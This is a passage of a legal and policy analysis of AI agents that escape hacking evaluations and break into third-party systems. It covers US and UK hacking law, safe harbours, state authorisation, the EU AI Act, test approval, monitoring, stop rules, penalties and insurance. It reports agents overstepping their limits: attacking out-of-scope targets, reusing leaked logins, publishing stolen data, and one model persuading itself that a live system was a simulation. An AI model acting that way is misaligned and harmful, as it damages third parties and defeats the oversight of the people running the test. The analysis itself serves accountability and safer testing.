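An agent that moves from the bank's website into a supplier's payroll system has left the agreed scope, even if it started from a computer it was allowed to attack and the two systems were configured to trust each other.

The law is less clear when the agent stays on the right computer but breaks a condition. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Liability under that part of the CFAA depends on which areas of a computer a person may enter, not on why they enter them.

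Federal prosecutors apply a similar limit to contracts. Under *9-48.000*, the Department of Justice's charging policy for the CFAA, they will not argue that someone exceeded authorised access because a contract automatically withdrew permission when a condition was met. If the bank's contract ends permission as soon as the agent opens a customer's file, prosecutors might therefore treat opening one as only a breach of contract. If the bank instead tells the lab clearly in writing to stop, and the lab reads and understands the message, prosecutors will treat any later access as unauthorised.

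In the UK, whether a test is lawful depends more directly on what the owner agreed to. A tester with permission to attack a system on Saturday probably cannot lawfully attack it on Monday, and permission to look for weaknesses does not cover deleting a database. The House of Lords held in 1999 that authority to view some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The case involved an American Express employee who opened customer accounts she had no work reason to open.

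If nobody at the lab knew that the agent had exceeded its permission, the lab's main risk is civil claims, from the bank for breach of contract and from the supplier for negligence.

### Safe harbours for security research

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that conduct within stated limits will not lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. Existing safe harbours mainly protect people who look for flaws in other people's systems, and none clearly covers a lab whose agent escapes during a test of the lab's own model.

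In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be designed to avoid harm, and its sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must use the results mainly to improve safety for the type of device or service accessed, or for its users.

The policy could cover an AI lab that uses an agent to look for flaws in a popular online service, takes care not to damage anything and reports what it finds. But most hacking evaluations measure the model's skill, not the security of the computer it enters. A lab needs no safe harbour on its own machines, so this matters only when the model enters someone else's, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI was studying Hugging Face's security. The agents also published some of the private data they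 took, which is hard to reconcile with research designed to avoid harm.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not pursue a CFAA charge over such incidents, helped develop the department's approach to good-faith research, according to Johnson. But his doubts about a charge concerned the statute's wording, so they do not suggest that an escaped agent is doing good-faith research.

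Many companies publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which invite outsiders to look for flaws in named systems and report them. Some also pay for useful reports. A lab could direct an agent at one of these systems if the policy allows automated tools. The startup XBOW did something close to this in 2025, when its automated testing system topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. The permission covers only the systems and methods the policy lists, so a lab cannot rely on it after an accidental break-in if the agent did not follow those terms.

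When outsiders test an AI model, the company that might take action against them is the lab that made it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI companies' terms of service banned much of this research and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. The paper asked companies to commit to not suing researchers who act in good faith and follow a disclosure policy, and to not suspending their accounts. Companies could carry out the second commitment by letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts for research.

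The proposal covers outside researchers testing released models and expressly excludes internal teams and testing before release. It could not have protected OpenAI in July, because a lab's promise not to enforce its own rights cannot waive Hugging Face's.

Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, but progress has been patchy. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a related exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms of service. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can choose whether to adopt.

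The UK has no equivalent of the American policy, but its government plans to amend the Computer Misuse Act. The National Security Bill will "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", according to a government briefing quoted in CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. Campaigners were still waiting for that bill in July 2026 (CyberUp Campaign, *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*).

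The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who described a very narrow proposed defence under UK cybercrime law. It would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a weakness, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people, or 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce, hold that accreditation. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

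An agent would probably fall outside this defence. Accredited researchers would have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans do not address whether running an AI system counts as doing so. Even if it did count, the agent's task in a hacking evaluation is to exploit weaknesses, which goes well beyond scanning for them.

### Crimes that a state authorises

Police and intelligence agencies sometimes need to break the law, for example when an undercover officer buys drugs or an informant stays in a criminal gang. The table compares three laws that allow this.

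| Law | Who can use it | Who authorises the conduct | Main limits | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(f) | US law enforcement agencies at every level of government, and US intelligence agencies | Whoever has the power under another law, such as a judge who issues a warrant | Those of the other law | Depends on the other law |
| UK Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 | Listed bodies, including the police, the intelligence services and the Financial Conduct Authority | A designated official of that body | Necessary for national security, for economic well-being, or to tackle crime or disorder; proportionate | Independent Judicial Commissioners, whom the body must notify within seven days |
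| Australia's Crimes Act 1914, Part IAB (controlled operations) | Federal police and certain other agencies | A senior officer | As little unlawful conduct as possible; no serious injury, sexual offence or serious damage to property | Ombudsman's inspections; a tribunal member must approve extensions beyond three months |

The British and Australian laws both require someone identifiable to decide in advance that the offence is justified. The decision covers particular conduct for a limited time, and an independent person can examine it later. The British official must also consider whether lawful conduct could achieve the same aim. Section 1030(f) contains no such conditions of its own. It provides only that the CFAA does not prohibit activity that is otherwise lawfully authorised.

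A private lab cannot use any of these laws on its own initiative, and a government evaluator can use them only if it belongs to one of the authorised bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, whose agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in some of its test runs, is not on the British list of such bodies. The 2021 Act also concerns people who use a relationship with someone to obtain information secretly, which does not describe a hacking agent. A warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 fits state hacking better, but only certain intelligence, defence and law enforcement bodies can apply for one. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department and is neither a law enforcement nor an intelligence agency.

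Parliament could give the UK institute more power. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for it, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. But a power to test models would not allow the institute to enter other people's computers unless Parliament expressly granted that power too.

Even a body on one of these lists would struggle to use its powers to cover an accidental escape, because an official cannot assess whether an intrusion is necessary if nobody has foreseen it. A planned intrusion would have to be necessary, and an evaluator probably doesn't need to attack an organisation without its consent when it could ask one to volunteer.

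### European rules on testing in the real world

Under Article 2(8), the EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and labs must still follow other EU law while they do the excluded work.

An accidental escape would probably not turn an evaluation into real-world testing under the AI Act. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act, which describes a deliberate trial. A lab whose agent escaped could therefore argue that the Act's exclusion still applied, but the exclusion would not protect it from hacking laws or a claim for compensation.

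Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. (Programmers also call an isolated test environment a sandbox, but that kind gives no legal protection.) If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. This protection from fines covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance.

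The company remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. If an agent being tested in a sandbox entered a hospital's network, the hospital could claim compensation as if there had been no sandbox. Article 57 also does not protect anyone from prosecution for hacking.

Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk systems in the real world outside a sandbox. These include systems for hiring staff and assessing creditworthiness. The company needs an approved testing plan, and the test can normally last up to six months and be extended once for the same period. The people taking part must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company is liable for any damage.

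These rules fit a hacking evaluation badly, because hacking is not one of the high-risk uses and nobody can reverse the copying of patient records. Article 60 is more useful as an example of how legislators can permit a risky test without leaving strangers to bear the losses.

### Whether governments should license dangerous tests

A government could go further and license some labs and evaluators to run tests that would otherwise be illegal. Supporters could argue that simulations are becoming less informative as models get better at recognising them. In the experiment the Law Commission described, some models behaved worse when they classified the environment as real. If simulations no longer pass as real, a lab may learn how a model behaves on live systems only after release, when far more people are exposed.

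A licence would also make the law more predictable. Small external evaluators cannot easily absorb a lawsuit or plan around a prosecutor's discretion. The Record describes a British researcher whose company had accessed a criminal's network while working with the police. A senior officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Industry groups replied that nobody could run a business or buy insurance on that basis.

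But labs can get most of this realism from targets that consent. Under an EU regulation on financial firms' digital resilience, authorities require certain banks and other firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Only a small team at the firm knows about the test in advance, so the defenders react as they would to a real attack. If the test includes outside suppliers' systems, the firm must arrange for those suppliers to take part. A lab could test an agent on the same kind of target, with real defences and staff, without attacking anyone who had not agreed.

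The main kind of test that consent cannot make lawful is an attack that spreads unpredictably across many owners' systems. Its harm would also be the hardest to limit, so simulation is the only defensible way to test it. Market manipulation raises a similar problem because neither an exchange nor a broker can consent for all the traders a false order might mislead. EU rules already require trading venues to provide environments where firms can test their algorithms, and these are much safer places to test an agent that might spoof.

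Today's hacking laws do not make an unforeseen escape a crime, so a licence would do little for careful labs. It would mainly protect labs that intended to enter a stranger's system or knew they would, and those labs have the weakest claim to protection. If the licence also blocked civil claims, people who had neither agreed to the test nor profited from it would bear its cost. Even Australia's rules on controlled operations, which serve criminal investigations, require the government to compensate innocent people for serious property damage.

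Other planned exemptions do not support such a licence either. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026) reports that the UK government wants AI sandboxes across several sectors to help companies test products where existing regulation slows innovation. A regulator can reasonably relax its own rules for a trial, but a company's right to keep intruders out of its computers is not the regulator's to waive.

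The case for a licence would be stronger if legislators adopted offences that do not require intention, such as those in the AI Agent Accountability Act or Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm. A lab could then be guilty because its safeguards were inadequate, so it would want to know beforehand what counts as adequate. A licence could specify the isolation and supervision that a dangerous test needs, and compliance could be a defence to the criminal charge. The lab should still have to compensate third parties, as in the EU's sandboxes, and the licence should not permit it to attack them deliberately.

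## How to approve and supervise a risky test

Each AI lab currently decides for itself which dangerous tests to run. Careful approval can prevent an attack on a third party, but it cannot make one lawful. The approval records will also help show a court what the lab knew.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI watched evaluations less closely than some of their other work. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security and monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside firms' test environments. It had generally run automated reviews only after tests finished, and only on a sample of transcripts. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on large training runs, which it considered riskier. Approvers would do better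 to start from what the model can do and access, regardless of what the lab calls the work.

### What the test must find out

Whoever proposes a test should write down which decision the result could change. In September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because internal tests showed that the model would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a lab would release its model whatever the score, the test has little benefit to justify the risk to people outside the lab.

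The question a test is meant to answer also determines which safeguards the testers must turn off. They need to turn off the filters to measure the model's maximum ability, but a test of how the model behaves for customers should keep every safeguard that customers get.

### Whether a simulation or a consenting target is enough

Risky tests should run by default in a simulation with no internet connection. In August, Anthropic made this its rule for hacking evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes the same position on training the company's most advanced models.

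The main argument for connecting a test to the internet is realism. In July the UK AI Security Institute let agents use the internet so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reported that the institute identified 19 events in which models from two labs went beyond the scope of the test. Before approving a connection, a lab should ask whether the team could put the necessary tools into a closed simulation beforehand.

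If a simulation would be too crude, the next choice is to run the test on the systems of an organisation that volunteers them. An agent can also leave a volunteer's network, so the same precautions apply.

A closed simulation can also encourage misconduct if the task is impossible. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot finish a task as intended often look for another way to do it. The approver can ask who has solved the challenge. Someone should also check that invented names don't match real ones. In one OpenAI test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real website.

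### Which offences are possible

The approver and a lawyer should then list what the agent might do if it escaped. For a hacking agent, the list will usually consist of break-ins that nobody at the lab wants, so a criminal charge would depend on what staff already knew. The lawyer should therefore read the reports on earlier runs. If they show the same escape repeatedly, the lab should not start another run until it has fixed the fault.

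A lab testing a trading agent has a strong reason to keep it in a simulated market, because good intentions would not protect the lab from European and British regulators.

### How often agents go out of bounds

The UK institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. If each run independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one unauthorised action passes 50 per cent by the ninth run and reaches about 82 per cent by the twentieth (1 − 0.918^20).

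Another lab could not just copy that figure into its approval form, because the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that block hacking. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in 141,006 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in in 20 runs is about 0.04 per cent. The sample of 122 is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 per cent, which would put the chance for 20 runs between roughly 60 and 96 per cent.

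The runs were not independent either. According to OpenAI, one of its agents reused a login token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible, so misconduct in one run helped another. Runs that share a network and a prompt can also share a mistake. In the extreme case, all 20 runs behave or all 20 misbehave. The chance of any misconduct is then only 8.2 per cent, but if it happens, there will be 20 unsanctioned actions.

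In September 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters switched off, had attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, and they harmed no one because everything was simulated.

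After such a result, OpenAI could not credibly claim surprise if Astra attacked a stranger's system in a similar test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, had also rated the model as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Anyone who approved such a test after reading the institute's result would find it hard to deny knowing the risk.

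Anthropic can more credibly say that its first incidents surprised it. It says its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution. A lab that avoided such tests to stay ignorant would have a poor defence to a negligence claim, because a court would ask what a reasonable lab would have found out.

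### Which safeguards to remove

The team should give a separate reason for removing each safeguard. A good reason to remove a filter is that it would block the task being tested, but that reason did not clearly cover every safeguard OpenAI left out in July. Anthropic is building controls that let employees run agents with weaker protections only if they deliberately choose to.

Anthropic now tells evaluators to write limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is misconfigured, the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction would still apply, and it is better evidence that the lab forbade what the agent did.

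### Who signs

The table compares the people who could approve a test.

| Signer | What they can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Whether the test will answer the question | Wants the result |
| Head of security | Whether the agent could reach outside systems | May not know whether the test is worth the risk |
| Legal counsel | Whose permission is missing and which laws apply | Depends on others for the technical facts |
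| Board committee | Whether the company should accept this kind of risk | Meets rarely and depends on management for information |
| Outside body | Whether the lab's reasons convince someone who does not need the result | Slow, and depends on the lab for access |

The research lead should propose the test but not approve it, because a lead facing a deadline may in good faith read an ambiguous warning as harmless. Anthropic found that human reviewers of its training tasks had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which let flawed tasks stay in use. It did not blame a conflict of interest, but someone waiting for the results would make that mistake more easily.

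Security and legal staff should each be able to veto the test for reasons within their own field. An executive who does not depend on the result should then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee can limit the kinds of test the lab runs without reviewing every request, and it can receive a report whenever an executive overrules an objection. Outside approval is worth the delay for the rare test that connects a highly capable model to the internet with its safeguards off.

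Adding more signatures does not always make a test safer, because each signer may assume that someone else has checked the network. Each signer should therefore confirm one specific fact in writing, such as "I confirmed on Monday that the environment was offline."

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already separates the people who advise from the people who decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders are also responsible for the company's growth, so the conflict of interest remains, but at a higher level.

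Such procedures can also miss internal tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with American and European legal requirements, covers models OpenAI has released. It covers internal use in only some cases, where the risk comes from models evading oversight. The research model in the July attack was for internal use only.

### What the written record proves

A good approval record helps the lab by showing what staff considered and why they thought the risk was acceptable. Suppose staff record on the form that the package server failed in May, that an engineer repaired and retested it on 6 July, and that the filters are off because they would block the task. If an agent then escapes through a different, unknown flaw, the form is evidence that the lab took reasonable care, whereas a form with only "Risk: low" written on it would be almost no evidence.

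The same record can also hurt the lab if it lists a weakness that nobody has fixed. If the lab wrote less down, prosecutors and claimants could still use messages, logs and testimony, and the lab would have nothing to show that it had considered the danger. Sending every assessment through the legal department would not solve this problem, because confidentiality usually covers legal advice but not the facts that the engineers knew.

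A court will also trust a record more if nobody could have changed it afterwards. OpenAI has recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that does not allow edits, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Approval forms should be stored the same way.

The most ambitious kind of record is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes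 that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The proposal covers only training, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, but a lab could easily adapt it to evaluations. The safety case's central claim would be that no agent in the test will act on a system without its owner's consent. The team would have to list its evidence and say what would prove the claim wrong. Since the people who write a safety case usually want the test to go ahead, somebody else should have the job of finding flaws in it.

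### What stops the run, and who watches

The lab should decide before the run what will stop it, because staff find excuses to continue more easily once results are coming in. Most importantly, it should decide what happens when nobody is sure. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping an evaluation in which agents had taken over a server. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

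This is a much better rule because doubt now counts in favour of stopping. But software can do a lot in 30 minutes. Hugging Face's investigators logged about 17,600 actions over roughly five days, an average of more than 70 every half-hour. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the slowest step is now the human decision. For a hacking test, it would be safer to stop the run automatically and let people decide whether to restart it. Anthropic does something similar. It blocks a suspected escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a human.

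For every shift, the lab should name someone outside the research team to watch each run, and that person should be able to stop it without asking the research lead. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from the affected tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question.

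The UK institute's case shows how much the safety of a test depends on monitoring. The evaluation started on 25 July. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so research teams have a reason to ask for less monitoring. The person who pays for the research should not decide how much supervision it gets. If a test is stopped, everyone who approved it should see the report on what went wrong and sign again before it restarts.

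### Dividing duties with an external evaluator

When an outside firm runs the test, each company can easily assume that the other has checked the network. Irregular's test environments were online by mistake in Anthropic's first three cases and, by Meta's account, in Meta's. OpenAI has also reported a case in which Irregular's test told the models they had no internet access when they did. The UK institute connected the agents on purpose and listed several forbidden systems, but it made the mistake of not telling them how they could and could not use the open internet.

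The company that builds the test network should check that it is isolated before every run, because that company controls the settings. The lab should then demand proof or repeat the check, because it removed the model's safeguards and knows best what the model can do. The contract should name the person responsible at each company. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation. That is a sensible division of labour, but Anthropic could still be careless if it accepted an organisation's promise without asking for proof or repeating the check.

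The contract should also list the addresses, accounts, actions and uses of the internet that the test permits. One person should check that the prompt and the network both match that list. Otherwise one company may write "you are offline" in the prompt while the other leaves an internet connection open. Any change to the target, the network or the safeguards should suspend the approval until both companies sign again.

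Either company should be able to stop a run without the other's consent, and both should have access to the logs. The evaluator should have to report problems within hours. The UK institute told OpenAI about its July incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping. These terms would not bind a hospital whose systems an agent had entered. The hospital could sue both companies, and an indemnity between them would only determine which one ultimately pays.

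### Outside assessors and the White House accord

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks on site reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception.

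The assessors will know far more than an ordinary outsider, but OpenAI keeps considerable control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

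The rules on publication are more encouraging. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are clearly better than METR's in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

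These organisations assess and report, which is different from approving a test. If their reports criticise a safeguard and OpenAI removes it again without answering the criticism, the reports will be strong evidence against the company.

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a lab follows its own approval procedure, and a committee could demand to know why an executive had overruled security staff. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It would matter legally mainly if a company falsely told the public that it was complying.

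Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The body could write common rules for approving tests, although its founders would share an interest in keeping those rules lenient.

### Whether the agent itself should obey the law

Developers could also try to build agents that refuse to commit crimes. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them.

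An AI agent that follows the law could still be useful in a hacking test. It could attack the bank that had volunteered and leave alone the payroll supplier that had not. Such restraint might have kept agents out of Hugging Face in July.

The agent must also get the facts right. Casar's letter quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5 "correctly identified that publishing the package would be a real-world attack" if its environment was real. The model then wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation, so knowing the law did not help. Labs make this error more likely when they tell a model that a live system is fake.

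In a test of maximum ability, an agent that mistakes a simulated hospital for a real one will refuse to attack it, and the lab will underestimate what the model could do for a criminal who got around the refusal. The lab could train the agent not to refuse, but the agent would then lack restraint in the test where an escape would do the most damage. It would be better to remove only its reluctance to attack permitted targets and keep its respect for the test's limits, but it is unclear whether training can reliably separate the two.

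## What it can cost and who will insure it

If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, the lab may have to pay penalties, damages and legal fees, delay its products, and pay more for insurance and borrowing. No one has published the total cost of any of the 2026 incidents. Penalties could be small relative to the size of the companies involved, while delays and court orders could cost them much more. Insurers are most likely to pay if the lab was merely careless, and least likely to pay if its leaders knowingly approved an offence.

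### Clean-up, damages and the cost of capital

The victim usually pays first. Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack and secure its systems, but it does not appear to have said what this cost. For comparison, IBM's 2025 survey put the average cost of a data breach at $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. Those averages are only a rough guide, because ordinary data thieves usually want to sell or exploit what they take. The California Attorney General says governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments.

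No court is known to have awarded damages over an AI test, but labs have paid large sums in other disputes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published its legal costs for the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's costs would be hard to separate from its other legal bills, since at least eight states were already suing it over ChatGPT when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press.

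Lenders and investors may charge a lab more if they expect its tests to lead to lawsuits. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt seems to yield around 8.5 per cent. Nothing published links either figure to the hacking incidents. Investors do not seem to have been put off. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) reportedly drew orders for about six times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

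A test on a live market can also lose money on trades. No AI test is known to have lost anything close to the $460 million that Knight Capital lost. A lab can limit these losses by putting little money in the account, provided the broker also stops the agent from trading with borrowed money.

### The maximum penalties

The table gives the maximum financial penalties under the main laws. Each law has its own conditions, so a single break-in would not violate all of them.

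| Law | Maximum penalty for a company | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices |
| California SB 53, on the most advanced AI | $1 million per violation | A large developer's failure to publish required documents, report certain incidents or follow its own published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | Breaches of similar duties |
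| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models |
| CFAA | $500,000 for a felony, $200,000 for a lesser offence, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher | Hacking |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Unlimited | Hacking |
| US Securities Exchange Act | $25 million in a criminal case | Wilful violations, including manipulation |
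| US Commodity Exchange Act | About $1.5 million per violation or three times the gain, whichever is higher, in a civil case brought by the CFTC | Manipulation |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Each country decides, but must allow at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover | Manipulation and insider dealing |
| UK Market Abuse Regulation | Unlimited | Manipulation and insider dealing |

The fixed amounts are small for a leading lab, but the others can grow with the lab's revenue or the victims' losses. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so 3 per cent would be $138 million. Its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion, and 3 per cent of that would be $1.05 billion. Under the CFAA, if an intrusion cost its victims $5 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million.

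SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is 400 times the Unfair Competition Law's. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but the title of its complaint cites only the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. To use SB 53's penalty for broken commitments, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke the framework the law required it to publish, not just an unpublished internal rule.

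### How California might count the violations

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts the whole attack as one violation, the maximum is $5,000. The maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if it counts each of the 80 loss-of-control incidents, $3.5 million if it counts each of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and about $85 million if it counts each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recorded.

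No court has decided what counts as one violation in this case. Some of the 80 incidents and 17,000 actions may not have been break-ins, and the state would have to prove that both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC were responsible for each violation. But the complaint allows the state to add up to 100 more defendants, each of which could owe its own penalties.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to a much larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, such as a brochure. If a court instead counted each Californian who read a misleading statement about OpenAI's tests, the maximum for a million readers would be $5 billion. A court would be very unlikely to impose that much. It can consider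 how serious and deliberate the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

An injunction may matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. If a judge ordered the company to isolate and monitor its tests in a particular way, it would have to pay for the extra work in every later test. Deliberately breaking the order could cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach would count as a separate violation.

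Having to give up profits could also be expensive for OpenAI, but it is unclear which profits came from the alleged violations. OpenAI sold only one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the state would have to show how much of its profit from that model depended on unsafe testing or misleading statements.

### Delay as a cost

The incidents have already delayed work at both labs. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past network controls on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and it reassigned engineers to deal with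 the problems.

Neither company has put a dollar value on these delays, and outsiders could not calculate one reliably. Some customers will wait for a late release, so the lab loses only the profit on sales it never makes. It can use its computers for other work during the delay, but if it has none, it still has to pay for them. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has agreed to spend $252 billion on computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

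Delay is more expensive when competitors keep working. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. However, if a pause prevents another break-in, it also saves money, so its net cost is lower than the lost sales.

### What ordinary insurance covers

Companies usually buy several kinds of insurance, and none fits an escaped agent well.

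| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely difficulty after a test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The company's own costs after an attack on its systems, and claims over data it failed to protect | The lab's agent attacked somebody else's systems |
| General liability | Claims for injury and for damage to physical property | Many American policies say that data is not physical property |
| Professional liability | Claims over mistakes in the company's services, mostly from clients | The victim is not a client |
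| Directors' and officers' | Claims against directors and senior managers, and some claims by investors | The company itself owes most of the money |

Professional liability cover is more useful to an external evaluator, because its client, the lab, may sue it over a badly configured network. Any of these policies may also exclude particular risks. Bloomberg Law warns that older exclusions for cyber incidents, data or technology can block a claim involving AI even if they don't mention AI.

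The victim's cyber insurance may pay for the clean-up. The insurer can then usually sue the lab in the victim's place (subrogation), and might do so even if the victim does not want to sue. But the insurer acquires only the victim's rights, so it would have the same difficulty as the victim in recovering purely financial losses for negligence.

### Deliberate acts

Section 533 of the California Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act", whatever the policy says, but allows them to pay for losses caused by negligence. California courts generally treat an act as wilful if the policyholder meant to cause harm, or acted deliberately while knowing that harm was highly probable or substantially certain.

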